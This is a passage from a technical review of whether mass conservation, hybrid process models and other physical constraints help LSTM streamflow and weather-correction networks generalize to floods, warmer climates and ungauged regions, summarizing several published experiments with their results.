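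Both networks did better with Daymet than with NLDAS, although Daymet's totals seem less accurate. The LSTM had learned to compensate for errors that varied from place to place. The MC-LSTM could do much the same by sending surplus rain to its loss cell. The experiment therefore mostly tests errors that an MC-LSTM handles well, and provides little evidence about missing rain, which the model cannot replace.

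Frame and colleagues suggest that conservation laws may be a poor foundation for a theory of catchments. A small difference in accuracy on ordinary years is weak evidence for such a broad claim. They make an exception for models of the whole Earth system, where unexplained losses in each catchment could eventually drain the simulated water cycle.

### One catchment or hundreds

Conservation was much more useful when Li and Zhao (2024), in *Role of the water balance constraint in the long short-term memory network*, trained a separate network for each of 531 American catchments. They gave the LSTM and the MC-LSTM almost the same number of weights and repeated each training run ten times. For comparison, they used EXP-HYDRO, a simple process-based model with one store for snow and another for the rest of the catchment. Their score was the Kling–Gupta efficiency:

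KGE = 1 − √((r − 1)² + (β − 1)² + (γ − 1)²)

Here r is the correlation between simulated and observed flow, β is the ratio of their averages, and γ is the ratio of their standard deviations. A perfect simulation scores 1.

With one year of training data, the median KGE was 0.03 for the LSTM, 0.46 for the MC-LSTM and 0.53 for EXP-HYDRO. With three years, the scores were 0.49, 0.58 and 0.61. With 15 years, both networks reached 0.68 and EXP-HYDRO only 0.63. Physical structure made up for the lack of data, but the fixed equations of EXP-HYDRO, the most structured model, limited how much it could learn from a longer record.

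Li and Zhao found in *Robustness of the long short-term memory network in rainfall-runoff prediction* (2024) that the MC-LSTM was significantly more accurate than the LSTM in 55% of catchments after three years of training data and in 37% after nine.

Li and Zhao's first study also tested extrapolation. In each of 475 catchments, they trained the models on six of the driest years and tested them on four other dry years and four of the wettest. They then swapped the roles of the dry and wet years. The table shows the median KGE.

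| Model | Trained on dry years, tested on dry | Trained on dry years, tested on wet | Trained on wet years, tested on wet | Trained on wet years, tested on dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| MC-LSTM | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| EXP-HYDRO | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

Training on dry years and testing on wet ones is the closer equivalent of withholding floods, and in this test the MC-LSTM beat the LSTM in 67% of catchments. EXP-HYDRO did better than both and lost almost no accuracy. All three models had scored about the same on dry years, so those scores did not predict how much they would differ on wet ones. In the reverse test, EXP-HYDRO lost the most accuracy and finished last. Its equations evidently suited wet years better than dry ones, even though it conserves water in both.

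These results conflict with Frame and colleagues' less than they seem to, because the networks had very different amounts of training data. In the dry-to-wet test, each network learned from six years of data. In the 2022 flood test, a network had up to 13 years from each of 498 catchments, or about 6,500 years in all, and some of those catchments were much wetter than others. A built-in water balance helps less when a network has that much data to learn from.

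The 2024 paper *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin* calls training on a single basin a common mistake. A rough comparison supports this advice. With Daymet rainfall, Frame and colleagues' LSTM reached a median KGE of 0.76 after training on nine years of data from hundreds of catchments, while Li and Zhao's reached 0.68 after training on 15 years from one. The test years differ, and Frame and colleagues averaged the predictions of eight networks, which also raises accuracy. Still, the difference of 0.08 is much larger than the difference of 0.003 between Li and Zhao's LSTM and MC-LSTM with 15 years of data. Mass conservation is thus most useful where a modeller has a short record and cannot add other catchments.

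Both research groups used the MC-LSTM, which enforces the water balance exactly, so their results may not apply to models with other constraints. Pokharel, Roy and Admiraal (2023) studied two other constraints in *Effects of mass balance, energy balance, and storage-discharge constraints on LSTM*. *A Mass Conservation Relaxed (MCR) LSTM Model for Streamflow Simulation Across CONUS* presents a version that loosens the conservation requirement.

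### Hybrid models on the largest floods

A hybrid model conserves water and also has explicit equations for how the water moves. In *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) repeated the withheld-flood test on 531 American catchments with an LSTM, the process-based model HBV, and a hybrid in which an LSTM sets HBV's parameters. They trained on every suitable year, a total of 9,489 across all catchments, and tested on another 3,429.

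Over the whole test period, the LSTM had a median NSE of 0.75, the hybrid 0.71 and HBV 0.64. The LSTM also predicted peaks up to the 25-year level slightly better than the other two. For rarer floods, the LSTM and the hybrid were about equally accurate. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues trained both five times and compared their median errors for floods of 25–50 years, 50–100 years and more than 100 years. They report that the hybrid did better in seven comparisons, the LSTM did better in three, and four were ties (which leaves one of the 15 unaccounted for). The differences between the two models were smaller than those between training runs of the same model. No model predicted the rarest floods well, with typical errors close to 60%.

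The average does not show the clear differences between regions. On floods above the 100-year level, the hybrid did better than the LSTM in a group of very wet catchments in the Pacific Northwest. The LSTM's highest prediction in this experiment was 78.9 mm a day, close to its theoretical ceiling of 83.9 mm. Of the ten catchments in that group with the largest errors, seven had floods above this ceiling. HBV and the hybrid have no ceiling, because rain that does not evaporate stays in their stores or flows out.

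In the dry centre of the country, the LSTM did better. Floods there often come from short, intense storms that send water straight over the surface. HBV, and therefore the hybrid, passes all rain through a store first, which delays and flattens the peak. The hybrid's LSTM can adjust the parameter that controls how quickly the stores fill, but during intense storms that parameter reached the limit of its permitted range.

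Mass conservation may have limited the hybrid in two of the largest floods, both in Oregon. The rivers carried more water than the gauges recorded as precipitation during the event. If the gauges missed some of the rain, a model that conserves water could reproduce the flood only if it already had enough water in storage. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues point out that melting snow could also explain the difference, in which case the error comes from HBV's snow equations.

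Baste and colleagues cite a somewhat different test in which a similar hybrid did outperform the LSTM on extreme floods. The evidence therefore slightly favours hybrids for the largest floods, but the advantage depends on the region and the test.

### The ceiling in a network trained on every flood

Withholding floods from training lowers the highest flow an LSTM can produce, because the network fits its weights to smaller flows. No forecaster would discard the largest floods on record, so Baste and colleagues kept them in the training data for their Swiss networks. They then used artificial storms to find the highest flow each network could produce.

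| Model and training data | Theoretical ceiling (mm/day) | Highest flow produced (mm/day) | Largest flow in training (mm/day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with 64 units, Switzerland | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| LSTM with 256 units, Switzerland | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| LSTM with 256 units, Switzerland and US | 194 | 110 | 299 |
| Hybrid, Switzerland | None | 144 | 183 |

Larger networks and more data raised the maximum flow the LSTMs could predict, but for every LSTM that maximum stayed far below the largest flood in its training data. The smallest network predicted no more than 60 mm, even when given 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days.

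One likely reason for the ceiling is that very high flows are rare. The Swiss training data include only 66 days with flows above 73 mm a day, about 0.01% of the total. Training minimizes the average error, so fitting those days better helps little if it makes predictions for ordinary days worse. Baste and colleagues note that giving high flows more weight in the loss improves flood peaks but reduces overall accuracy. They think better training might solve the problem, although the loss functions they tried only lessened it.

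The ceiling had little effect on scores in Swiss test years without artificial storms, where the LSTM had a median NSE of 0.84 and the hybrid 0.79. The LSTM also had smaller errors on the heavy-rain days that Baste and colleagues selected. In four catchments, the hybrid got the timing of flows right but drifted further from the observed amounts over the test period. Baste and colleagues suspect errors in the measured water balance, which a model that conserves mass cannot correct.

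An MC-LSTM also has no upper limit on the flow it can predict, but it underestimated high flows more than the LSTM did in the 2022 test. To predict a record flood, a model must be able to produce a large enough flow, but it also needs accurate rainfall data and a good rule for how quickly water reaches the river, neither of which mass conservation provides.

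## Warmer decades, withheld seasons and unfamiliar places

The floods in the previous tests happened in a climate much like that of the training years. To test how well models perform when the climate changes, hydrologists can use a differential split-sample test, in which they train the models on years with one climate and test them on years with another.

These tests deserve special weight because predictions are checked against river gauge measurements, whereas predictions for a simulated warmer climate are checked against another model. The inputs also change together, as they do in nature, unlike in experiments that add 4 °C to a temperature record and leave the other inputs unchanged.

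The main weakness of testing models on warmer decades is that streamflow records rarely contain more than 1 or 2 °C of warming, while planners often ask about 3 or 4 °C. Forests, farming and measuring equipment also change over several decades. A model that receives only weather data and fixed catchment properties has no information about those changes, so they, rather than the climate, may cause some of its errors in later years.

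### Wet years and dry years

Several earlier studies compared wet and dry years, as Li and Zhao did with their single-catchment networks. *Robustness of Process-Based versus Data-Driven Modeling in Changing Climatic Conditions* (2020) tested an LSTM, a simple water-balance model and the land-surface model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 161 European catchments. All three lost accuracy, and the losses generally grew as the test climate moved further from the training climate. The land-surface model, which has the most detailed physics, was relatively robust, unlike the LSTM. According to the study, LSTMs in general need not share this weakness, because they can also learn from differences between places.

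The models performed particularly poorly when evaporation in a catchment switched between being limited by energy and being limited by water. That switch changes how much rain reaches the river and how much evaporates, and mass conservation alone does not determine this split.

Bai, Liu and Xie (2021), in *Simulating runoff under changing climatic conditions*, compared an LSTM with two conventional models on 278 American catchments. All three lost the most accuracy when trained on wet years and tested on dry ones. The LSTM's losses depended mainly on how much the training and test periods differed, while the conventional models' losses depended mainly on the climate of the test period. A longer training record improved the LSTM's predictions but had little effect on the other two models. Bai and colleagues therefore preferred the LSTM where data are plentiful and the conventional models where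 data are scarce.

A smaller study of six snow-influenced Swiss catchments had a similar result. Natel de Moura, Seibert and Detzel (2022), in *Evaluating the long short-term memory (LSTM) network for discharge prediction*, found that an LSTM fitted the training years much better than HBV but did no better, and sometimes worse, in the test years. Training on more years made the LSTM more robust, and they considered the one trained on the longest record robust enough for a drier period.

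None of these studies included a mass-conserving network. They compared unconstrained LSTMs with conventional models that have both a closed water budget and explicit process equations, so they can't show whether the budget or the equations made the conventional models more robust. The LSTM's ranking also depended on the amount of training data, so a larger test is more informative.

### Central European rivers after 1.4 °C of warming

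Bohl and colleagues collected records from 918 catchments in Austria, Switzerland, southern Germany and eastern France, leaving out rivers with large reservoirs. They trained their models on 1960–1990 and tested them on 2000–2023, when the median catchment was 1.4 °C warmer. They also separately scored the five warmest years in each catchment, which were 2.0 °C warmer than the training period.

The test withheld places as well as years. Bohl and colleagues divided the catchments into five groups and trained the LSTM and a hybrid on four groups at a time, so each network's predictions, including those for 1960–1990, are for rivers left out of its training data. The drop in scores between the cold and warm periods therefore can't come from the networks having fitted the quirks of a particular river's cold-period flows.

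The hybrid works like the one Baste and colleagues tested, except that only two parameters of each HBV copy change daily and the rest stay fixed within a period. Bohl and colleagues also calibrated HBV alone on each catchment. To predict a river as if it had no gauge, they ran HBV with the parameters of the ten most similar other catchments and averaged the results. The table also shows HBV with parameters calibrated on the river itself, the usual approach in climate studies.

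| Model | Median NSE, 1960–1990 | Median NSE, 2000–2023 | Median NSE, five warmest years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Hybrid | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| HBV, parameters from similar catchments | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| HBV, calibrated on the same river | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Median NSE fell by 0.04 to 0.05 for the LSTM, 0 to 0.03 for the hybrid and 0.02 to 0.03 for HBV with borrowed parameters. Calculating the change for each catchment before taking the median gives slightly smaller losses of 0.03 to 0.04 for the LSTM, 0 to 0.02 for the hybrid and 0 to 0.01 for HBV. By this measure, the hybrid and HBV did not differ significantly.

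The LSTM was still the most accurate model in every period by NSE. Its lead over the hybrid was 0.08 in the cold years, 0.04 in 2000–2023 and 0.06 in the five warmest years, so the lead did not shrink steadily as the climate warmed. The two models tied at 0.69 in the warmest years by the Kling–Gupta efficiency.

HBV calibrated on the same river lost about as much accuracy as the LSTM, although it conserves water and uses the same process equations as the other HBV version. Part of that loss arose because its cold-period score comes from the data used to calibrate it. Even so, conserving water and using a full set of process equations did not guarantee a small drop. The HBV version with borrowed parameters dropped less but was less accurate in every period, which is one reason that a change in score is a disputed measure of generalization.

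### The size of the change in flow

Average flow fell between the two periods, so Bohl and colleagues could compare the predicted and measured changes. That comparison may matter more to a water manager than a difference of a few hundredths in NSE.

| | Change in mean flow, 2000–2023 | Change in mean flow, five warmest years | Change in high flows, five warmest years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | −4.6% | −9.4% | −9.7% |
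| LSTM | −8.5% | −12.6% | −13.4% |
| Hybrid | −7.6% | −10.1% | close to observed |
| HBV, borrowed parameters | −5.0% | −7.4% | close to observed |

The LSTM exaggerated the loss of water in both periods. For a river that carried 500 mm a year in the cold period, the observed decline for 2000–2023 would be 23 mm, while the LSTM's would be about 43 mm. Wi and Steinschneider found an error in the same direction using artificial warming, whereas this test used real weather.

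Bohl and colleagues report that the hybrid's changes agree well with observations, which is fair for the five warmest years. Over 2000–2023, however, the hybrid overestimated the decline in mean flow by 3 percentage points, almost as large an error as the LSTM's. HBV was very close in that period but underestimated the decline in the warmest years. The hybrid and HBV both conserve water exactly, so their different responses must come from their parameters.

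Results for extremes were mixed. On days with the highest 1% of flows, the LSTM's underestimate grew from 8% in the cold period to 13% in the warmest years, while the hybrid's shrank from 12% to 11%. All the models predicted too much water during droughts. The hybrid's excess stayed at about 9% in both periods, but the excess from HBV with borrowed parameters rose from 9% to 16%. The LSTM best matched the observed change in the lowest annual flows in the warmest years.

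### Snow

The hybrid's smaller loss of accuracy did not extend to catchments where snow makes up more than 30% of precipitation. The table shows median NSE for the snowy catchments without much glacier ice and for catchments with less snow.

| Model | Less snow, 1960–1990 | Less snow, warmest years | Much snow, 1960–1990 | Much snow, warmest years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
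| Hybrid | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| HBV, borrowed parameters | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

All three models lost much more accuracy in the snowy catchments. Bohl and colleagues compared the change in Kling–Gupta efficiency in each of these catchments and found no significant difference between the models. The LSTM was the most accurate in every period, although it has no equations for snow.

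The process equations seem to have been part of the problem. HBV calculates snowmelt from air temperature alone. Bohl and colleagues compared the snowpack in the models with separate estimates for Switzerland and Austria, and found that the hybrid simulated 24% too little snow in the cold period and 33% too little in the warmest years. HBV's shortfall grew from 22% to 37%. Both models also predicted too little flow during the melt season.

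Snow that the gauges missed is another likely cause, since HBV and the hybrid, unlike an LSTM, can't compensate for it. Hydrologists often correct for it by multiplying the snowfall in HBV by a factor, which Bohl and colleagues left out because it is hard to transfer between catchments. In the snowy catchments, the hybrid's average flow was already 8% too low in the cold period and 14% too low in 2000–2023, compared with 1% and 7% for the LSTM. Conserving mass exactly when the input is incomplete may have made these predictions worse.

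### What the hybrid's smaller loss can be credited to

Bohl and colleagues conclude that hybrids are a good choice for studies of climate impacts, especially on rivers without gauges. Their results support this for catchments with little snow and warming of up to about 2 °C. The results are much weaker evidence about conservation constraints, because the hybrid contains a whole process model, the strongest kind of physical knowledge in the earlier ranking. The study didn't include a mass-conserving LSTM, so it can't separate the effect of the closed budget from that of the other equations.

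The hybrid's network also calculated a new set of fixed parameters from the weather of 2000–2023, without using flow measurements, while HBV kept its parameters from 1960–1990. Recalculating the parameters may have helped the hybrid, although HBV with borrowed parameters lost just as little accuracy without doing so.

### Whole regions without gauges

Applying a model to a new place can also take it outside its training range. Feng, Beck and colleagues (2023), in *The suitability of differentiable, physics-informed machine learning hydrologic models for ungauged regions*, withheld American catchments in two ways, using the same ten years for training and testing. They first withheld a random tenth of the catchments at a time, so most withheld catchments still had neighbours in the training data. In the harder test, they divided the country into seven regions and withheld one whole region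 at a time.

They tested an LSTM and several hybrids of the kind Bohl and colleagues later used. The table gives median results across 531 catchments, using the hybrid with two parameters that change daily. The last two columns show how well the models predicted each river's trend over the ten years in the withheld regions.

| Model | NSE, random catchments withheld | NSE, region withheld | R² of trend in mean flow | R² of trend in high flow |
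|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Hybrid | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.88 | about 0.77 |

The models were about equally accurate when random catchments were withheld, but when whole regions were withheld, the hybrid was modestly better at predicting daily flow and much better at predicting trends. When the withheld rivers had neighbours in the training data, the LSTM's R² was 0.87 for trends in mean flow and 0.76 for trends in high flow. In unfamiliar regions, it underestimated the increases on the rivers where flow rose most.

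These trends test the response to rainfall more than the response to warming, because ten years is too short for much warming and annual flow depends heavily on how wet each year is. Feng and colleagues measured the trends in cubic metres per second per year, which gives large rivers more influence on R². The hybrid had no advantage for trends in low flow, which all the models predicted poorly. Feng and colleagues suspect HBV's groundwater equations, in which outflow is simply proportional to storage.

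The size of the hybrid's lead depended on the rainfall data. When Daymet replaced the older dataset used in the table, the hybrid's NSE in withheld regions rose from 0.59 to 0.62, while the LSTM's stayed at 0.55. Feng and colleagues suggest that the older data have larger precipitation errors, which hurt the hybrid more because it has to conserve mass. With either dataset, the hybrid did better in most regions but not all. Both kinds of model did equally badly in the southern Great Plains, where flash floods are common and water drains through cavities in the rock.

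Feng and colleagues attribute the hybrid's advantage to its restricted structure. In an LSTM, information about soil or land cover can affect almost every step of the calculation. In the hybrid, it can act only through HBV's parameters, so the network has a simpler relationship to learn. Their maps of one parameter that controls runoff showed similar national patterns whether or not the training data included the region. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on the whole set of process equations, because a mass-conserving LSTM would have the same closed budget and still let catchment properties influence all its gates.

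The hybrid also predicts evapotranspiration, although it was trained only on streamflow. Its predictions had a median correlation of 0.84 with a satellite estimate, and withholding whole regions from training hardly changed this. The comparison is valuable because it tests the loss side of the water budget. But much of the correlation probably comes from the seasons, since any sensible model predicts more evaporation in summer than in winter. It provides little evidence about how much the loss would grow in a warmer climate.

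Bohl and colleagues' test resembles the easier of these two, because they also chose the withheld catchments at random. Neither study tested models on a whole unfamiliar region in a warmer period, the conditions they would face in much of the world where rivers have no gauges.

### A summer missing from the training data

Weather services use statistics to correct forecasts for individual stations, partly because a forecast model's grid can place a mountain station more than 100 m too high or too low. In *Physics-constrained deep learning postprocessing of temperature and humidity*, Zanetta, Nerini and colleagues (2022) trained networks to make these corrections at 131 Swiss stations. The networks predict air temperature, dew point (the temperature at which the air's vapour would start to condense), pressure, relative humidity and the ratio of water vapour to dry air.

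Two equations from thermodynamics connect these five outputs. For temperatures above freezing, the one for relative humidity is

RH = 100 × exp[aT_d ÷ (b + T_d) − aT ÷ (b + T)]

where T is the temperature and T_d the dew point, both in °C, a is 17.368 and b is 238.83. The other equation calculates the vapour ratio from dew point and pressure. These are not conservation laws, but they restrict the outputs in much the same way as a closed budget, and leave three of the five for the network to predict freely.

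Zanetta and colleagues compared an unconstrained network with one that had a hard constraint, one that had a soft constraint, and one that applied the equations only after training. In an ordinary test, all four had an average temperature error of about 1.35 °C. The hard constraint was still useful because it removed every inconsistency, including relative humidity above 100%.

They then trained the networks without data from June, July and August and tested them on those months. Errors grew on the hottest days, and the constraints made no noticeable difference. The equations still hold in summer, but they don't determine how much a forecast needs correcting. Suppose the real temperature is 30 °C and the dew point is 15 °C, which gives a relative humidity of 40%. A network that predicts 27 °C, 13 °C and 42% satisfies the equation, even though its temperature is 3 °C too low. The networks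 also received the time of year as an input, so the summer dates were unfamiliar too, a problem the thermodynamic equations don't address.

Zanetta and colleagues found that constraints helped a little when they reduced the training data to as little as 1%, or about 200 examples per station. They suggest that physical constraints help a network fill gaps within its training range but can't correct its behaviour outside that range. This agrees with Li and Zhao's finding that conservation helps most when the record is short, though their dry-to-wet test also showed some benefit outside the training range.

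### Process equations as a penalty

Yu, Dhaliwal and Chakraborty (2026), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Predicting Nitrous Oxide Flux*, used much more physical knowledge but imposed it softly. Nitrous oxide is a greenhouse gas that soil microbes produce from nitrogen, mostly on farmland. Yu and colleagues took equations from DayCent, a process-based soil model, which calculate the emission from two sources. One is 2% of the nitrogen that microbes convert from ammonium to nitrate. The other is

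N₂O = N_gas ÷ (1 + R)

where N_gas is the total nitrogen gas released when microbes break down nitrate, and R is the ratio of ordinary nitrogen to nitrous oxide in that gas. If the soil releases 10 g of nitrogen in this way and R is 4, then 2 g of it leaves as nitrous oxide.

Training minimized the squared difference from the measured emission plus λ times the squared difference from the DayCent value. For a single day, the prediction that minimizes this sum is

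(measured + λ × DayCent) ÷ (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, training therefore pulls the network's prediction toward the midpoint between the measurement and the value from the DayCent equations. Even a perfect prediction is penalized whenever those equations are wrong, which would not happen with a penalty for violating a conservation law, provided the data obey that law.

Yu and colleagues used 8,271 daily measurements from four American sites. When they tested on randomly withheld days from all four, the penalty made predictions worse, lowering the average R² from 0.41 to 0.09 at λ = 1. When they withheld one farm entirely, the penalty helped, raising R² from −71.7 to −12.6 at λ = 0.7, the best value they tried. The withheld farm had acidic soil averaging 11% sand, while the other sites had slightly alkaline soil averaging 61%.

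An R² of −12.6 is still very poor, since it means the average squared error was almost 14 times as large as it would be if the model predicted the farm's mean emission every day. Without the penalty, it was about 73 times as large. Cycles, another process-based soil model, scored about −0.2 at this farm without calibration, so the penalized network was much worse than a conventional model. That score makes Cycles look somewhat better than it was, since it predicted low emissions almost everywhere and missed most of the peaks.

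Yu and colleagues think the penalty reduces accuracy on familiar soils but keeps predictions plausible on unfamiliar ones. The direction of the effect was clear over ten training runs, but the benefit may not depend on the details of the equations. Any penalty that discouraged extreme predictions might have reduced such large errors, and the experiment did not include a penalty without soil science for comparison. Nearly all the inputs came from Cycles rather than measurements, and 78% of the data came from a single site. Withholding each of the four sites in turn, as Feng and colleagues did with their seven regions, would show whether the benefit extends beyond one farm.

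## Streamflow models given warmer inputs

Streamflow records contain only 1 or 2 °C of warming, so hydrologists use sensitivity tests to study larger changes. They change one or more inputs of a trained model and examine how its output responds. There are no measured flows for the altered weather, so they have to judge the response by physical reasoning or by comparison with other models.

### More runoff from a warmer California

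In 2022, Wi and Steinschneider trained an LSTM on 15 catchments in California, then raised the input temperatures by 1, 2, 3 and 4 °C without changing the precipitation. Runoff should fall with warming, since these catchments have almost no glacier ice to add meltwater. Three process-based models predicted less runoff in every catchment, but the LSTM predicted more in six of the 15. On the Feather River, the process-based models predicted that annual runoff would fall by between 16 and 26 mm per degree of warming, while the LSTM predicted a slight increase.

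Ordinary tests had not revealed this problem. In withheld years, the LSTM had an average NSE of 0.86, compared with 0.79 for the Sacramento model, the best of the process-based models. An LSTM trained on the 15 coldest years and tested on the 10 warmest still scored 0.79. This suggests that a network can pass this kind of differential split-sample test and still respond in the wrong direction to stronger warming.

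The same study tried two ways of adding physical knowledge to the LSTM without a conservation constraint. The first trained it to predict a process-based model's evapotranspiration as well as streamflow. The LSTM matched that evapotranspiration very well, and its predictions of it rose with warming, but its streamflow errors hardly changed. The second added soil moisture as another output, and runoff rose in even more catchments. No equation connected the outputs, so the network could predict both more evapotranspiration and more runoff from the same rain. A closed water budget would rule out that combination over a long period.

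The second approach gave the LSTM a process-based model's evapotranspiration as an input. With values from the Sacramento model, predicted runoff no longer rose with warming in any of the 15 catchments. With values from either of the other two models, it rose in more catchments than before. All three process-based models simulated streamflow well on the Feather River, but their estimates of seasonal evapotranspiration differed greatly. The Sacramento model's estimates were closest to a satellite estimate.

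A larger training set also helped. An LSTM trained on 531 catchments across the United States predicted rising runoff in only 27 of them, all in the West. Nine of the 27 have permanent snow and ice on more than 1% of their area. Extra melt there could raise the flow for a while, so some of the increases may be realistic. Other catchments among the 27, in southern California and Arizona, have little or no snow and no obvious physical reason for an increase.

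### Two formulas that agree until the climate warms

The 2022 test mainly checked the direction of the response. In 2024, Wi and Steinschneider examined the size of the response, using 212 catchments that drain into the Great Lakes and the Ottawa River. They trained an LSTM, an MC-LSTM and an MC-LSTM-PET on 141 of these catchments, with data from 2000 to 2010. For comparison, they calibrated three process-based models: HBV, the Sacramento model and HYMOD.

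To judge the responses without measured flows, Wi and Steinschneider used two formulas for potential evapotranspiration (PET). The Hamon formula uses only temperature and day length:

PET = 1.2 × 29.8 × D × e(T) ÷ (T + 273.2)

Here PET is in millimetres a day, D is the number of daylight hours, T is the air temperature in °C, and e(T) is the maximum pressure of water vapour at that temperature, in kilopascals. The Priestley–Taylor formula starts from the energy available at the surface:

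PET = 1.1 × R × s ÷ (s + γ)

R is the depth of water that the day's net radiation could evaporate, s is the slope of e(T), and γ is nearly constant, at about 0.066 kPa per °C near sea level. With the factors 1.2 and 1.1, the two formulas give almost the same average PET in today's climate.

Hamon PET rises faster with warming than Priestley–Taylor PET. If a day warms from 15 to 19 °C, Hamon PET rises by about 27%, because it is almost proportional to e(T). In the Priestley–Taylor formula, the fraction s ÷ (s + γ) rises by only about 8%. Net radiation also rises, generally by less than 5%, because the surface loses less heat in the calculation. Across the training catchments, the gap between the two formulas averaged about 16% after 4 °C of warming.

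Earlier studies had found that temperature-based formulas such as Hamon's exaggerate the rise in PET, so Wi and Steinschneider reasoned that a sound model should lose considerably less water with Priestley–Taylor PET than with Hamon PET. The models fit past flows about equally well with either formula, so we can't use historical accuracy to tell whether a model does this.

They trained every model twice, once with each formula. They then added 4 °C to every day's minimum and maximum temperatures, recalculated PET, and left rain, sunlight, humidity and wind unchanged. The table shows the median change in mean flow.

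| Model | Hamon PET | Priestley–Taylor PET |
|---|---|---|
| Process-based models | −17% to −25% | −6% to −9% |
| LSTM | Within the same range | −20% |
| MC-LSTM | Within the same range | Larger loss than the process-based models |
| MC-LSTM-PET | Within the same range | Close to the process-based models |

For a river that carries 400 mm a year, the process-based models predict a loss of 24 to 36 mm with Priestley–Taylor PET, and the LSTM predicts 80 mm. The LSTM predicts almost the same losses with both PET formulas. The MC-LSTM also responds little to the choice of formula, although it conserves mass exactly. Only the MC-LSTM-PET follows the process-based models with both formulas.

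Accuracy in today's climate did not predict these differences. On the 71 catchments left out of training, each of the three networks had a median Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE) above 0.71, compared with 0.54 to 0.58 for process-based models with parameters taken from a nearby catchment. The LSTM had the highest NSE of the three networks, and the MC-LSTM-PET had the smallest bias in total flow.

### Why only one network followed PET

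A simplified example shows how two networks can agree on the past and disagree about warming. Suppose that in the training data PET is always 0.2 mm a day for each degree of temperature, and that evaporation is always 80% of PET. A network could learn either of these rules:

loss = 0.8 × PET

loss = 0.16 × temperature

Both rules fit the data perfectly and give a loss of 2.4 mm on a 15 °C day, when PET is 3 mm. If the day warms by 4 °C, Hamon PET rises by about 0.8 mm, and both rules add 0.64 mm to the loss. Priestley–Taylor PET rises by only about 0.3 mm, so the first rule adds 0.24 mm, while the second still adds 0.64 mm.

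The LSTM behaved as if it had learned the second rule. Its inputs included both temperature and PET, which rose and fell together in the training data. Daily temperature had an average correlation of 0.94 with Hamon PET and 0.83 with Priestley–Taylor PET.

An MC-LSTM can conserve mass and still learn the second rule. If its gates respond mainly to temperature, it sends too much water to the loss cell as the air warms.

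The MC-LSTM-PET has similar gates, but its daily limit can correct their error. For example, if its loss cell releases 3.5 mm on a day when PET is 3 mm, the model counts only 3 mm as loss. If 4 °C of warming then makes the gates release 4.4 mm, the limit holds the loss to 3.3 mm with Priestley–Taylor PET and 3.8 mm with Hamon PET. The limit has no effect on days when the loss cell releases less than PET, so the limit must have applied often, or training with it must have changed how the gates respond.

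### Warmer places are also sunnier

The Great Lakes LSTM might have failed because its training catchments covered too narrow a range of temperatures. To check this, Wi and Steinschneider repeated the test with an LSTM trained on 531 catchments across the United States, many of them much warmer. This national LSTM doesn't take PET as an input, but it takes sunlight, temperature and vapour pressure, which are most of what is needed to calculate PET. Sunlight and rain stayed at their historical values, while vapour pressure rose with temperature because the dataset's values are estimated from the daily minimum temperature.

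For the 29 of its catchments in the Great Lakes basin, the national LSTM predicted a median streamflow loss of about 25%, which is 16 to 19 percentage points more than the process-based models predicted with Priestley–Taylor PET. The same network had usually predicted the right direction of change in the 2022 test, so more varied training data corrected the direction in most places but not the size of the change.

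The earlier comparison of PET and sunlight in paired catchments also suggests where the network's 25% comes from. Among catchments with nearly equal precipitation, those that are 4 °C warmer have about 20% less flow, which is close to the network's prediction. But the warmer catchments also have about 20% higher PET, partly because they are sunnier, and warming alone would raise PET by only 11.5%.

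If the difference in flow is proportional to the difference in PET, warming alone would reduce flow by about 11.5%. This estimate is rough because the paired catchments also differ in soil, vegetation, snow and the timing of rain, but it is much closer to the process-based models' 6% to 9% than to the network's 25%. The national LSTM appears to have learned a real difference between places and attributed all of it to temperature, although sunlight causes part of it.

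### A closed budget with the wrong flows

The MC-LSTM's loss cell provides a check on the model's internal water flows. If the cell represents evapotranspiration, its daily outflow should match an independent estimate. Wi and Steinschneider compared the outflow with estimates from GLEAM, which combines satellite observations with a soil-moisture model. They did not train any of the models on evapotranspiration.

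The MC-LSTM's median KGE, where 1 is a perfect match, ranged from 0.53 to 0.57, depending on the catchments and years. The Sacramento model and HBV scored 0.79 to 0.80, and the MC-LSTM-PET did about as well.

Most of the MC-LSTM's shortfall came from poor correlation. On many days, its loss cell released two to five times as much water as GLEAM estimated. Such large daily losses can leave the long-term total unchanged, since losing 10 mm on one day and nothing on the next four removes as much water as losing 2 mm on each of the five days. Training compares only streamflow with measurements, so the loss cell can release water whenever that improves the streamflow prediction. With the PET limit, these excessive daily losses almost disappeared.

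GLEAM and all the models in this comparison calculate PET with the Priestley–Taylor formula, so GLEAM is not a fully independent check, and some of its agreement with the MC-LSTM-PET comes from the shared formula. But the MC-LSTM received the same PET values as an input and still matched GLEAM poorly, so the model also needed a rule connecting PET to water loss.

### What the PET limit depends on

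The MC-LSTM-PET's results depend on the PET formula it receives. With Hamon PET, it lost as much water as the LSTM did, so the modeller still has to choose the right formula. This is difficult because a formula that works well in today's climate can fail in a later one. Ley, Bormann and Casper give an example in *Climate change impact assessment on a German lowland river*. Hydrologists had used the Haude formula successfully on the river Ems in the recent climate, but its results for a changed climate were questionable. The paper also concludes that an LSTM needs physical restrictions to behave plausibly in climates beyond its training data.

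Larisa Tarasova, who reviewed Wi and Steinschneider's preprint, called the limit rather crude because it assumes that all lost water evaporates, and asked why they had not used hybrid models instead. In the final paper, Wi and Steinschneider describe the MC-LSTM-PET as a limited case of the hybrid approach and suggest adding estimates of withdrawals and groundwater flow to its constraints.

*Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (2026) addresses water that enters a catchment without appearing in the precipitation record. Its model, PECAN, has a strict version and a relaxed version that can exchange water with sources other than precipitation. The relaxed version suits catchments with incomplete records, but letting the model add or remove water weakens the mass-conservation constraint.

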